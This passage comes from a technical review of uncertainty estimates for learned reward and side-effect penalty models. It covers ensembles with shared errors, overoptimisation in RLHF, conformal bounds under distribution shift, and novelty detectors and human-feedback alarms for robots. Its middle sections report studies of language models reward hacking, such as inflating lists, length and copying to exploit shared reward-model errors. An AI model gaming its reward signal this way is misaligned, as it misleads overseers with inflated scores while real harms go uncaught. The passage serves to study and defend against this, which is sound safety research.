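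## What happens when the agent optimises against an uncertain model

Singh compared disagreement with error along recorded and simulated walks, and the image studies used photographs that the experimenters had chosen. A planner, however, chooses its own inputs by searching through possible plans. This search favours plans with a low predicted penalty, including ones where the model has missed the harm. If the planner also subtracts uncertainty from a plan's score, it favours plans with low uncertainty estimates, so the remaining mistakes are those where the model has missed the harm and the uncertainty estimate is also low.

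*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same problem for language models. A model can predict existing labels well and still be unreliable on the outputs that optimisation selects.

### A thousand harmful plans

Suppose 1,000 of a robot's possible plans cause harm, and five penalty models score every plan. Each model misses 10% of the harmful plans and gives them a penalty of 0. The planner uses the largest of the five predictions, so a harmful plan goes unpenalised only if all five models miss it.

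If the models miss plans independently, the chance that all five miss a given plan is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 1,000 plans is about 1%. If instead 5% of the plans involve something like the paper sculpture, which all five models miss for the same reason, about 50 harmful plans get through. Each model can still miss 10% overall, so testing the models one at a time gives the same result in both cases.

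| Harmful plans the search covers | Chance that at least one gets through, independent errors | With the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.1% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100% |

The first row is a test on randomly chosen plans. The ensemble catches 95% of those even with the shared error, which looks respectable. The last row covers plans chosen by a strong optimiser. A threshold on disagreement wouldn't catch these plans either.

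Whether the robot then picks one of the 50 plans depends on the task reward. These missed plans have a predicted penalty of 0, so only task reward separates them from the harmless plans, and a shortcut that breaks something can have a very high task reward.

### What averaging leaves behind

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the general case for ensembles of judges that score a language model's responses. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own, and that these parts are independent. With J judges,

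variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their average. Adding judges shrinks only the individual part of the error. Disagreement depends only on that part too, so it contains no information about c.

The next step is to let an optimiser pick the best-scoring of K candidates. If v is the variance of the average's error, the ensemble overrates the chosen candidate by at most

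√(2 v log K)

in expectation. This assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and it leaves out any constant offset that applies to all the candidates. The table shows the bound for five judges, each with an error variance of 1, and 1,000 candidates.

| Share of the error variance that is common to all judges | Expected disagreement | Bound on overrating |
|---|---|---|
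| 0% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 3.6 |

A single judge has a bound of 3.7, so adding four more barely improves the bound when the judges share 90% of their error variance. Disagreement is a tenth of its value in the first row, even though the bound is twice as large. A designer who took low disagreement as a sign of safety would prefer the worst of the three ensembles.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a designer can't identify the shared part of the error from the scores alone. If five models all give a plan a penalty of 0, the true penalty may be 0, or it may be 10 with every model 10 too low. The scores are the same in both cases, so only an outside check can distinguish them. But the check can also be wrong. If a designer compares the ensemble with one stronger judge, random noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Comparing the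 ensemble with two checks whose errors are independent removes this artefact.

### How well disagreement tracked error in reward models

Most experiments on this problem use reward models that learn from people's comparisons of language model responses. None of these experiments use a side-effect penalty.

The early results were discouraging even before any optimisation. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built each ensemble member from a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer. They then fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons between summaries, using a different random half of the data for each member.

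Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on the full data set and used it to generate labels for the ensemble, so the ideal prediction was the oracle's probability that one summary beats the other. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. The average predictions were well calibrated against human labels, so the total uncertainty was about right, but the epistemic part predicted error poorly.

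Using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label also worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect this is because all the ensemble members start from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each member stays close to that model, but this also keeps the members close to one another. Gleave and Irving tested only summarisation, and note that similar ensembles had helped to choose questions in simulated robotics and Atari games, where each model was trained from scratch.

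### Cautious ensembles under strong optimisation

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured what happened after optimisation and obtained much more encouraging results. Asking people to judge every output would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then used its scores for the final outputs as the "true" reward. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

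Their ensembles had five members with the same pretrained base and training data. The members differed in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The optimiser used the members' average reward, their lowest reward, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

It also worked in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, with n as high as 12,500 in these tests. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the language model itself in small steps. PPO usually includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the original model's behaviour. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.)

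Optimising a single reward model often led to overoptimisation, where the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward starts to fall. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final true reward over the typical single model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation entirely, but the plain average did not when the labels were noisy.

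PPO was a harder test, in which the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5 times when the optimiser used their average, but only about 20% when it also subtracted the variance. Optimising the average therefore moved the language model towards responses that the members disagreed about, and penalising variance mostly prevented this. The variance doesn't show how far the model moved towards responses that every member overrated. Such shared errors also limit the lowest-reward rule, which Coste and colleagues say prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward.

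### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied where the members' errors come from. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

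On familiar data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, the figures were:

| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 71.4% | 0.8 |
| Helpful answers in a dialogue | 69.2% | 0.6 |
| Factual consistency of news summaries | 91.3% | 0.5 |

This similarity disappeared when the models were used to select outputs. On the first two tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. The models' rankings also became less alike during reinforcement learning on the Reddit summaries. The drop was largest when the KL penalty was weak, and agreement was lowest between models with different pretraining.

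The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed because models from the same pretraining run shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues took the responses that one model ranked highest and had the other models score them. Models from the same pretraining run also scored these responses highly, probably because they had inherited the same features and so the same overestimates. Models from other runs gave them markedly lower scores, and this gap also appeared with larger models.

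Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the original model's output on 85.3% of prompts when a typical single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five. Under reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

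Some errors remained even in those ensembles. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries roughly doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

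People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, so the reward models had learned a real but weak tendency. Optimisation then pushed length and copying far beyond anything in the training data, where all the ensemble members extrapolated in the same direction. A penalty model could fail in the same way. If matte objects broke slightly less often than shiny ones in the training house, a planner might treat every very matte object as safe to knock over.

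### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles can practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The choice of ensemble doesn't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues got better results even though they used a single pretraining run, which was the weaker option in the later study.

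The labels are a more likely explanation. In the synthetic experiments, the same model wrote the labels and graded the outputs, and the added errors were random flips, which don't lead every member to learn the same wrong rule. Human labels contain consistent tendencies, such as the slight preference for length, that every member can learn.

The studies also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues looked for a high final score from their 7-billion-parameter model, with no decline during optimisation. If that model gave higher scores to lists, more lists would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues searched for specific habits such as overusing lists. They also used a second evaluator, the language model PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the same preference data. PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking than the evaluator trained on that data, which suggests that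 an evaluator with the same training data as the ensemble misses some of the ensemble's errors.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads on one shared network did about as well as three separate networks, again as judged by a large reward model. That model could have missed errors that all three heads shared, so the result may depend on the choice of measure.

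### From rewards to penalties

With a penalty, the dangerous error is underestimating harm. Using the highest penalty predicted by any member of an ensemble is equivalent to using the lowest predicted reward, and it protects the robot only if at least one member predicts the harm.

This limit applies to all three of Coste and colleagues' rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them as limits or approximations of one formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a language model against a learned reward.) For penalties, the formula becomes

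penalty used = β × log(average of exp(cₖ / β))

where cₖ is the prediction of model k and a smaller β means more caution. As β grows, the result approaches the average. As β shrinks towards 0, it approaches the largest prediction. When β is large compared with the spread, the result is close to the average plus the variance divided by 2β.

The unfamiliar lamp has a true penalty of 10 and predictions of 1, 9, 2, 10 and 3. The formula gives 5.7 at β = 10, 7.8 at β = 2 and 9.8 at β = 0.1, so making the robot more cautious by lowering β brings its estimate closer to the true penalty. The paper sculpture also has a true penalty of 10, but its predictions are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the estimate can never exceed 1, however small β is.

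Penalties may be somewhat harder to exploit than rewards, because the optimiser has less to gain from the model's errors. A reward model can overrate a response by any amount, but a predicted penalty can't fall below 0, so a plan can gain at most the penalty it should have received. A robot with a known task reward also has only one learned term in its objective, while in the language-model experiments the learned reward made up most of the objective. This doesn't limit the harm, since a robot might crush the sculpture to save a single move. These experiments didn't test whether overoptimisation is milder for side-effect penalties.

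### Making caution depend on the variance

A fixed KL penalty holds the language model back equally whether the reward models agree or not. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, make it stronger where they disagree. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that the scores for a single response varied widely. Their method multiplies the charge for moving away from the original model by the variance σ² of those scores. In their analysis, the best policy then chooses each response with probability proportional to

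π₀ × exp(R / (β σ²))

where π₀ is the response's probability under the original model, R is its average predicted reward, and β is a constant.

In one experiment, researchers trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with ordinary PPO and 80 with a variance-weighted version. They then scored the results with a larger reward model. Variance weighting reduced the share of runs that produced a worse model than the original from 29% to 5%, but the average rewards, 0.31 and 0.34, did not differ significantly.

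The risk also fell by 5 to 29 percentage points in six comparisons with two other language models. Those six are weaker evidence about real uncertainty estimates, because the stated uncertainty was correct by construction. A language model stated an interval for each reward, and the experimenters drew the training reward at random from that interval and treated its midpoint as the true reward.

The theory similarly assumes that each estimate's error is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a known variance. An error that all ten models share breaks this assumption, because it shifts the average without raising the variance.

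Applying the formula directly to penalties can also make an agent less cautious when the models disagree. Suppose a robot's original policy is equally likely to brush past the lamp or take a harmless detour with the same task reward. The lamp's average predicted penalty is 5, so R is −5, and β is 1. If the models nearly agree and the variance is 1, the robot brushes past the lamp 0.7% of the time. With the actual spread of predictions, the variance is 17.5 and the robot brushes past the lamp 43% of the time, because high variance keeps it close to its original, risky behaviour. The method suits an agent whose original policy is known to be safe. Otherwise, the uncertainty should increase the penalty instead of weakening its effect.

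Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, take the more direct approach of choosing the response with the highest lower confidence bound on reward. Their model allows some labellers to be more reliable than others, and they prove that the expected loss from this choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of comparisons grows, so four times as many comparisons would halve the loss. For penalties, the robot would use an upper confidence bound. But the proof assumes the true reward is linear in known features, so, as with the linear posteriors in the lava examples, more comparisons can't make up for a missing feature.

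The starting point of training still seems to matter as much as Gleave and Irving suspected. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common uncertainty methods for reward models and found that model size and initialisation had the largest effect on accuracy and calibration. It also concluded that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices, which is a reason not to treat the exact numbers from 2022 and 2023 as fixed limits.

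### Learned costs as constraints

The nearest thing to a learned side-effect penalty in language models is the cost model in Safe RLHF. People compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. One network learns a reward from the first set of comparisons, and another learns a cost from the second. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, training then maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d)

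where d is the allowed average cost and the algorithm adjusts λ during training to enforce that limit. The term λ × cost acts as a penalty, with the difference that a learned cost can be negative.

Safe RLHF in this form uses the cost model's prediction as if it were certain. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin and a test. During training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below a threshold. The trained model then answers a separate set of m prompts, and the method computes

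upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation of the costs) / √m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is below the threshold, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe model stays below a limit that the user sets. They report that the method produced safe models with high probability in tests on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

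"Unsafe" in this proof means that the average *predicted* cost is too high. The standard deviation measures how much the predicted cost varies across responses, not how much several cost models disagree about the same response. The bound therefore accounts for chance in which test prompts were sampled, but not for errors in the cost model.

Suppose a model's responses to 1,000 test prompts have an average predicted cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 3, and the threshold is 0. The 95% upper bound is −0.34, so the tested model passes. Now suppose the cost model misses a kind of harm in 5% of the responses and underestimates their cost by 20. The true average is +0.5, so the tested model should have failed. Testing 100,000 responses would move the bound to −0.48 and make the wrong result look more certain.

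Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the same cost model scores responses in both training and testing. If training finds responses whose harm the cost model underestimates, the test will underestimate it too.

In Chittepu and colleagues' method, a threshold of 0 also might not mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. They train the cost model only on comparisons, which don't fix the zero point, and leave out the terms that Safe RLHF adds to push harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below it.

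A cap on the average can also hide rare, severe harm. If 99 responses have a cost of −0.6 and one has a cost of 50, the average is about −0.09, which meets a limit of 0. A side-effect penalty can't be negative, so harmless plans can't cancel out a harmful one, but a generous cap on the average would still allow the harmful plan. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a follow-up method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This could catch the response with a cost of 50, but only if the cost model detects the harm. Checking this would require people to label a sample of the trained model's own responses, including some that the cost model rates as low-cost.

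## Recalibration, conformal bounds and novelty detectors

If labels on a sample of a robot's actions show that a penalty model's uncertainty estimates are too low, the designer can correct them without retraining the model, by multiplying the estimates by a factor or adding a margin that covers most of the errors in the sample. Both corrections work only if later errors resemble the sampled ones. Novelty detectors are meant to identify inputs for which this assumption is doubtful.

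### Rescaling

The simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor, chosen so that intervals on held-out data contain the true value at their stated rate. This suits estimates like those in Singh's robot simulator, where disagreement ranked the errors well but was far too small.

Even there, a single factor wasn't enough, because Singh found that the disagreement was too small by a factor of 6.6 after one step, 31 after 100 and 42 after 368. He fitted a separate factor for each number of steps, using nine of the ten recorded episodes and testing on the remaining one. For the released system, coverage at one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the 68% target at every length he tested. At two standard deviations, coverage was still too low, at 84% after 100 steps instead of 95%. Very large errors were more common than a normal distribution implies,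 and stretching the intervals doesn't change the shape of the error distribution.

The released system may have trained on these episodes, so Singh also tested his own models on episodes they had never seen. Only 72 of 180 checks gave acceptable coverage, and the method failed the criterion he had set in advance. Yet pooled coverage after 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target, apparently because intervals that were too wide in some cases offset intervals that were too narrow in others. Accurate pooled coverage doesn't help a robot that has to act in one particular case.

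Rescaling also leaves the ranking of the spreads unchanged. For the paper sculpture, the ensemble's spread was too small by a factor of about 22, and a factor fitted on familiar vases would be far from 22. Multiplying every spread by 22 would give the familiar vase a penalty of 10 ± 16. If all five models had predicted exactly 0 for the sculpture, the spread would be 0 and no factor could widen it.

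### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the ranks of past errors instead of assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. In the version known as split conformal prediction, the designer trains the penalty model and then has people label n further examples that played no part in training. For a penalty, a suitable error is the true value minus the predicted one, so that a large error means the model missed harm. If the designer allows a miss rate of α, the margin is the error with rank

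⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a 10% miss rate, this is the 90th smallest. If that error is 3, the planner adds 3 to every predicted penalty.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old error.

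This argument holds for any distribution of errors and any model, however poor, because a poor model gets a larger margin. A 10% miss rate requires at least nine labels. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, and no finite margin comes with a guarantee.

The 90% coverage is only marginal, meaning it is an average over all inputs. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, cite proofs that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guaranteed 90% coverage for each input under every possible distribution would need intervals of infinite expected length.

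### Weighting the old errors for a new house

In a new house, the robot's errors may no longer be exchangeable with those in the old house. This can lower coverage, as in the following two-group example, which is similar to one in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Suppose 90% of the objects in the old house are furniture and 10% are ornaments, while the new house has equal numbers of each. The 99 calibration examples are 89 pieces of furniture, all with errors below 1, and ten ornaments with errors of 1, 2, 3, ..., 10. The margin is the 90th smallest error, which is 1. It covers all the furniture but only about one ornament in eleven, so coverage in the new house is about 55%.

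The remedy is to weight each old error by

w(x) = probability of input x in the new house / probability of x in the old house

which is about 0.56 for furniture and 5 for ornaments. The object that the robot is about to touch also gets its weight, but its error is unknown, so the method counts it as infinite. The margin is then the smallest error at which the errors up to that size make up 90% of the total weight. In this example it is 9, and coverage returns to about 91%. If the new house had more furniture instead, the margin would tend to shrink, since, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes, a shift towards easier inputs lowers it.

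Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to create an artificial shift and aimed for 90% coverage.

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary margin | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary margin | 82.2% |
| Shift, weighted by the true ratio | 90.8% |
| Shift, weighted by an estimated ratio | 91.0% |

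To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the ratio is proportional to p / (1 − p). This method requires many inputs from the new setting but no labels for them.

Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted examples determine the margin. By a standard formula, the 99 examples in the furniture case are about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how aiming for a stricter level can give a guarantee for the particular set drawn.

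The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the correct penalty for each input doesn't. The rug that the old owners walked on in boots and the new owners treasure breaks this assumption. The method gives it an ordinary weight, and every old label marks walking on it as harmless.

### Objects absent from the calibration data

If an object had zero probability in the old house, its ratio is infinite. Weighting therefore assumes that any input that can occur in the new setting could also have occurred in the calibration data, an assumption that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally.

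The formula counts an object's own weight as an infinite error, so once that weight exceeds 10% of the total, no finite margin can cover 90% of the total weight. If the old errors' weights add up to 99, the margin becomes infinite when the object is more than 11 times as likely in the new house as in the old one.

An infinite margin is the right result here, because the old errors contain no information about the object. A robot could then ask, keep away, or use the largest penalty on its scale, such as the 10 in Anand and Saisubramanian's vase domain.

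Estimated ratios can hide the problem. In the wing-noise test, a random forest sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which made its weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues kept the forest's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the ratio at 99. That was a sensible numerical fix in their test, but in a penalty model the capped inputs would be the ones that most need a warning. A classifier that receives only the vase and carpet indicators also gives a laptop the same ratio as bare floor. Richer inputs such as images make the ratio harder to estimate, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this difficulty as a main obstacle to using conformal methods under shift.

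The same assumption appears in theory about reward models. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds a reward model's error on an optimised language model's outputs by its error on the training data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the outputs move away from that data. The bound holds only if every output could have appeared in the training data, so it doesn't cover an optimiser that finds something entirely new.

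### Bounds that don't need the ratio

A designer who can't estimate the ratio might still be able to estimate an upper limit on the size of the shift. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes widening the bounds enough to keep the promised coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. The designer has little basis for choosing that distance for a house that nobody has inspected.

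One can also keep the margin and calculate how far coverage might fall. *C-GRPO* (2026) does this for language-model training, where the guaranteed coverage falls as the total variation distance between the old and new data grows. When a model was calibrated on school mathematics with a target of 88%, measured coverage stayed above the guaranteed minimum even on much harder science questions. But this can be an easy test to pass, since the minimum would be only about 38% at a distance of 0.5.

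Adaptive methods update the margin after each outcome, raising it after a miss and lowering it slightly otherwise. *Green SARC* (2026) tested this on forecasts of AI agents' resource use, calibrating on short conversations and deploying on long ones. The fixed bound was too cautious, covering 98.8% of cases against a target of 90%, and updating reduced coverage to 90.0%. Under the standard update rule with that paper's step size of 0.02, a single miss lowers the permitted miss rate from 10% to 8.2%.

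This feedback is easy to collect for resource use but scarce for side effects, because a robot often can't detect harm it has caused.

### Alarms learned from a person's objections

A drone experiment comes much closer to a learned side-effect penalty. In the method of Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a person watches flights and stops any that look unsafe. The state in which each of these flights ended becomes an example of an unsafe state. For a new state, the system computes

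score = distance to the nearest unsafe state − distance to the nearest safe state

and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. It sets the threshold by scoring each unsafe example against the others and applying the conformal rank rule. Since all the calibration examples are unsafe, the guarantee limits missed harms directly. Among future flights that become unsafe, the share without an alarm is at most ε on average, where the designer chooses ε. Nothing limits the false alarms.

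In the main simulation, the drone's planner didn't know about several pillars, and a collision counted as unsafe. With data from 25 unsafe flights, missed harms stayed within the limit. Feldman and colleagues also tried a pure novelty detector, a version that used only the distance to the nearest safe state. It met the same limit but raised many false alarms, because a harmless new starting position could be far from every recorded safe flight.

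They then changed where the drone started, and therefore which pillars it tended to hit. With ε at 5%, the miss rate stayed near 5% as long as both kinds of collision appeared in the data, even if one kind made up only a quarter of the examples. If one kind was missing, the miss rate rose sharply as that kind became more common. Their theorem gives the minimum coverage as

1 − ε − N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)

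where N is the number of unsafe examples and d is the total variation distance between old and new unsafe states. If a missing kind of collision makes up a quarter of the new ones, d is at most 0.25, and the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 53%.

The alarms were much more reliable than a penalty built from the same data. The table gives the share of 50 simulated flights that ended in a collision, with ε set to 10%.

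| How the planner used the data | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 52% |
| Switched to minimising a learned risk score when risk was high | 50% |
| Avoided the suspected unsafe region as if it were solid | 32% |
| Paid a penalty for entering the region | 30% |
| Switched to following earlier safe flights after an alarm | 14% |

With the penalty, collisions moved to the corners of the pillars. Once a planner avoids the suspected region, the remaining collisions are necessarily outside it, so the calibration no longer applies. The best method used the original policy until an alarm, which kept the flights similar to the calibration data up to that point. Lowering ε consistently reduced collisions for this method but had little effect on the others.

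Like side effects, these collisions were harms that the planner's objective left out, though a collision is simpler than an owner's preferences. In a second test, a person watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The system's average miss rate again stayed within the limit, whichever image features it used to measure distance. Simple features fitted to the safe flights gave fewer false alarms than those of CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

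### Networks that measure distance

A distance-aware network is more uncertain about inputs farther from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the best-known example, SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which adds spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process to an ordinary network. Spectral normalisation limits how far each hidden layer can stretch its inputs. In networks with skip connections (where a layer's input is added to its output), it also helps keep different inputs apart. The Gaussian process replaces the last layer, and its variance is low near training examples and returns to its prior value far from them. Unlike an ensemble, SNGP needs only one network and one forward pass.

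The Gaussian process helps with the lava that sensors recorded as half dirt and half grass, because it gives lava a higher variance than dirt. The linear model treated lava as an average of the two known terrains, so with 99 labels for each, the variance was 0.005 for lava and 0.01 for dirt. If the rewards of two cells instead have a prior correlation of exp(−distance²/2), the model treats lava as a point some distance from both terrains, and the same labels give a variance of 0.12 for lava and 0.01 for dirt. Unlimited labels for dirt and grass would only reduce the variance for lava to 0.11.

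Another detector, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), learns a central point for each class and measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest of these points. A feature-distance detector uses an existing network's features to compare a new input with the training examples. A density detector fits a probability distribution to the training inputs or their features and flags inputs that have low probability under that distribution.

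A test of SNGP on a reward model comes from Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their model predicts which of two responses people would prefer. It divides the predicted difference by

u = √(1 + λ × variance)

where λ is a constant, so unfamiliar pairs get a prediction closer to a tie. A difference of 4, for instance, means 98% confidence if u is 1 but 73% if u is 4. When u was above a threshold, the system sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it judges.

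The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs test whether a model can ignore misleading style.

| Who judged the pair | All pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 68.0% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for a random 44% | 77.1% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for the most uncertain 44% | 81.9% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 88.1% | 78.9% |

The uncertainty estimate was clearly useful for choosing which pairs to check. But accuracy on the hard pairs stayed almost 14 points below that of DeepSeek-R1 alone, because many comparisons that the reward model got wrong were not sent to DeepSeek-R1. On safety questions, choosing by uncertainty gave higher accuracy than choosing at random on RM-Bench (92.7% against 91.6%) but lower accuracy on RewardBench (90.0% against 91.6%). These differences are small, and the uncertainty rule may have sent fewer safety questions to DeepSeek-R1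 than random choice did.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong penalties

A novelty detector estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, not whether its predicted penalty is wrong. If a beanbag is new to the robot but its predicted penalty of 0 is correct, the detector raises a false alarm. The detector can also miss a familiar object in a harmful new context. Suppose the robot could unplug an extension lead without harm in the old house, but an identical lead powers a freezer in the new one. A detector that examines only the lead would not flag it.

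*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) recommends considering both an input's distance from the training data and its distance from the decision boundary, where a classifier would switch its answer. This would help with a familiar object near the boundary, but the lead is close to the training data and far from the boundary, so both measures indicate confidence.

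Even a perfect novelty detector can miss wrong penalties and flag correct ones. Suppose a new house contains 1,000 objects, of which 50 are unfamiliar. The model assigns the wrong penalty to ten objects, five of them unfamiliar and five familiar but in a new context. A detector that flags exactly the 50 unfamiliar objects has an AUROC of 1 for novelty, but it produces 45 false alarms and misses half of the wrong penalties.

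### Combining the signals

The best argument for using several methods is that they have different weaknesses. An ensemble can flag the lamp because its models predict conflicting penalties. A detector can flag the paper sculpture, for which the models predict similar penalties, if its features differ enough from those of familiar objects. A person can then say whether the unfamiliar object matters, so a false alarm about a beanbag leads to one question instead of a detour every day. If the ensemble and the detector each miss 20% of the wrong penalties, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%.

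The main objection is that their misses may not be independent, because all these signals can depend on the same learned features. In the released version of Singh's simulator, the ensemble members shared a trunk that contained 89% of each member's parameters. A detector that uses the trunk's features has the same blind spots as the ensemble. If the trunk represents the sculpture the way it represents a cushion, the penalty models agree, the distance to the training data is small, and the estimated ratio of new to old probability is ordinary. A robot that asks only when one of these signals is high won't ask, and the combined miss rate could be as high as 20% instead of 4%.

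Training the detector separately, or running it on raw sensor data, would make it less likely to miss the same changes as the penalty models. Using raw data would cause more false alarms, though, because raw images also change with the lighting. Diversity training could make the penalty models disagree more, but only about information their features preserve.

A more dependable check is to ask some of the questions about randomly chosen actions that no signal has flagged. If 1% of those actions would cause harm that the model doesn't predict, 100 random questions have a 63% chance of including at least one, and 300 have a 95% chance. The answers would also provide calibration data from the new house. Answers about actions chosen for their high uncertainty can't be used directly for this, because those actions aren't a representative sample. Ninety-nine random answers would be enough for a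 new conformal margin with a 10% miss rate, but that margin could still be too small for every one of the rare harmful actions.
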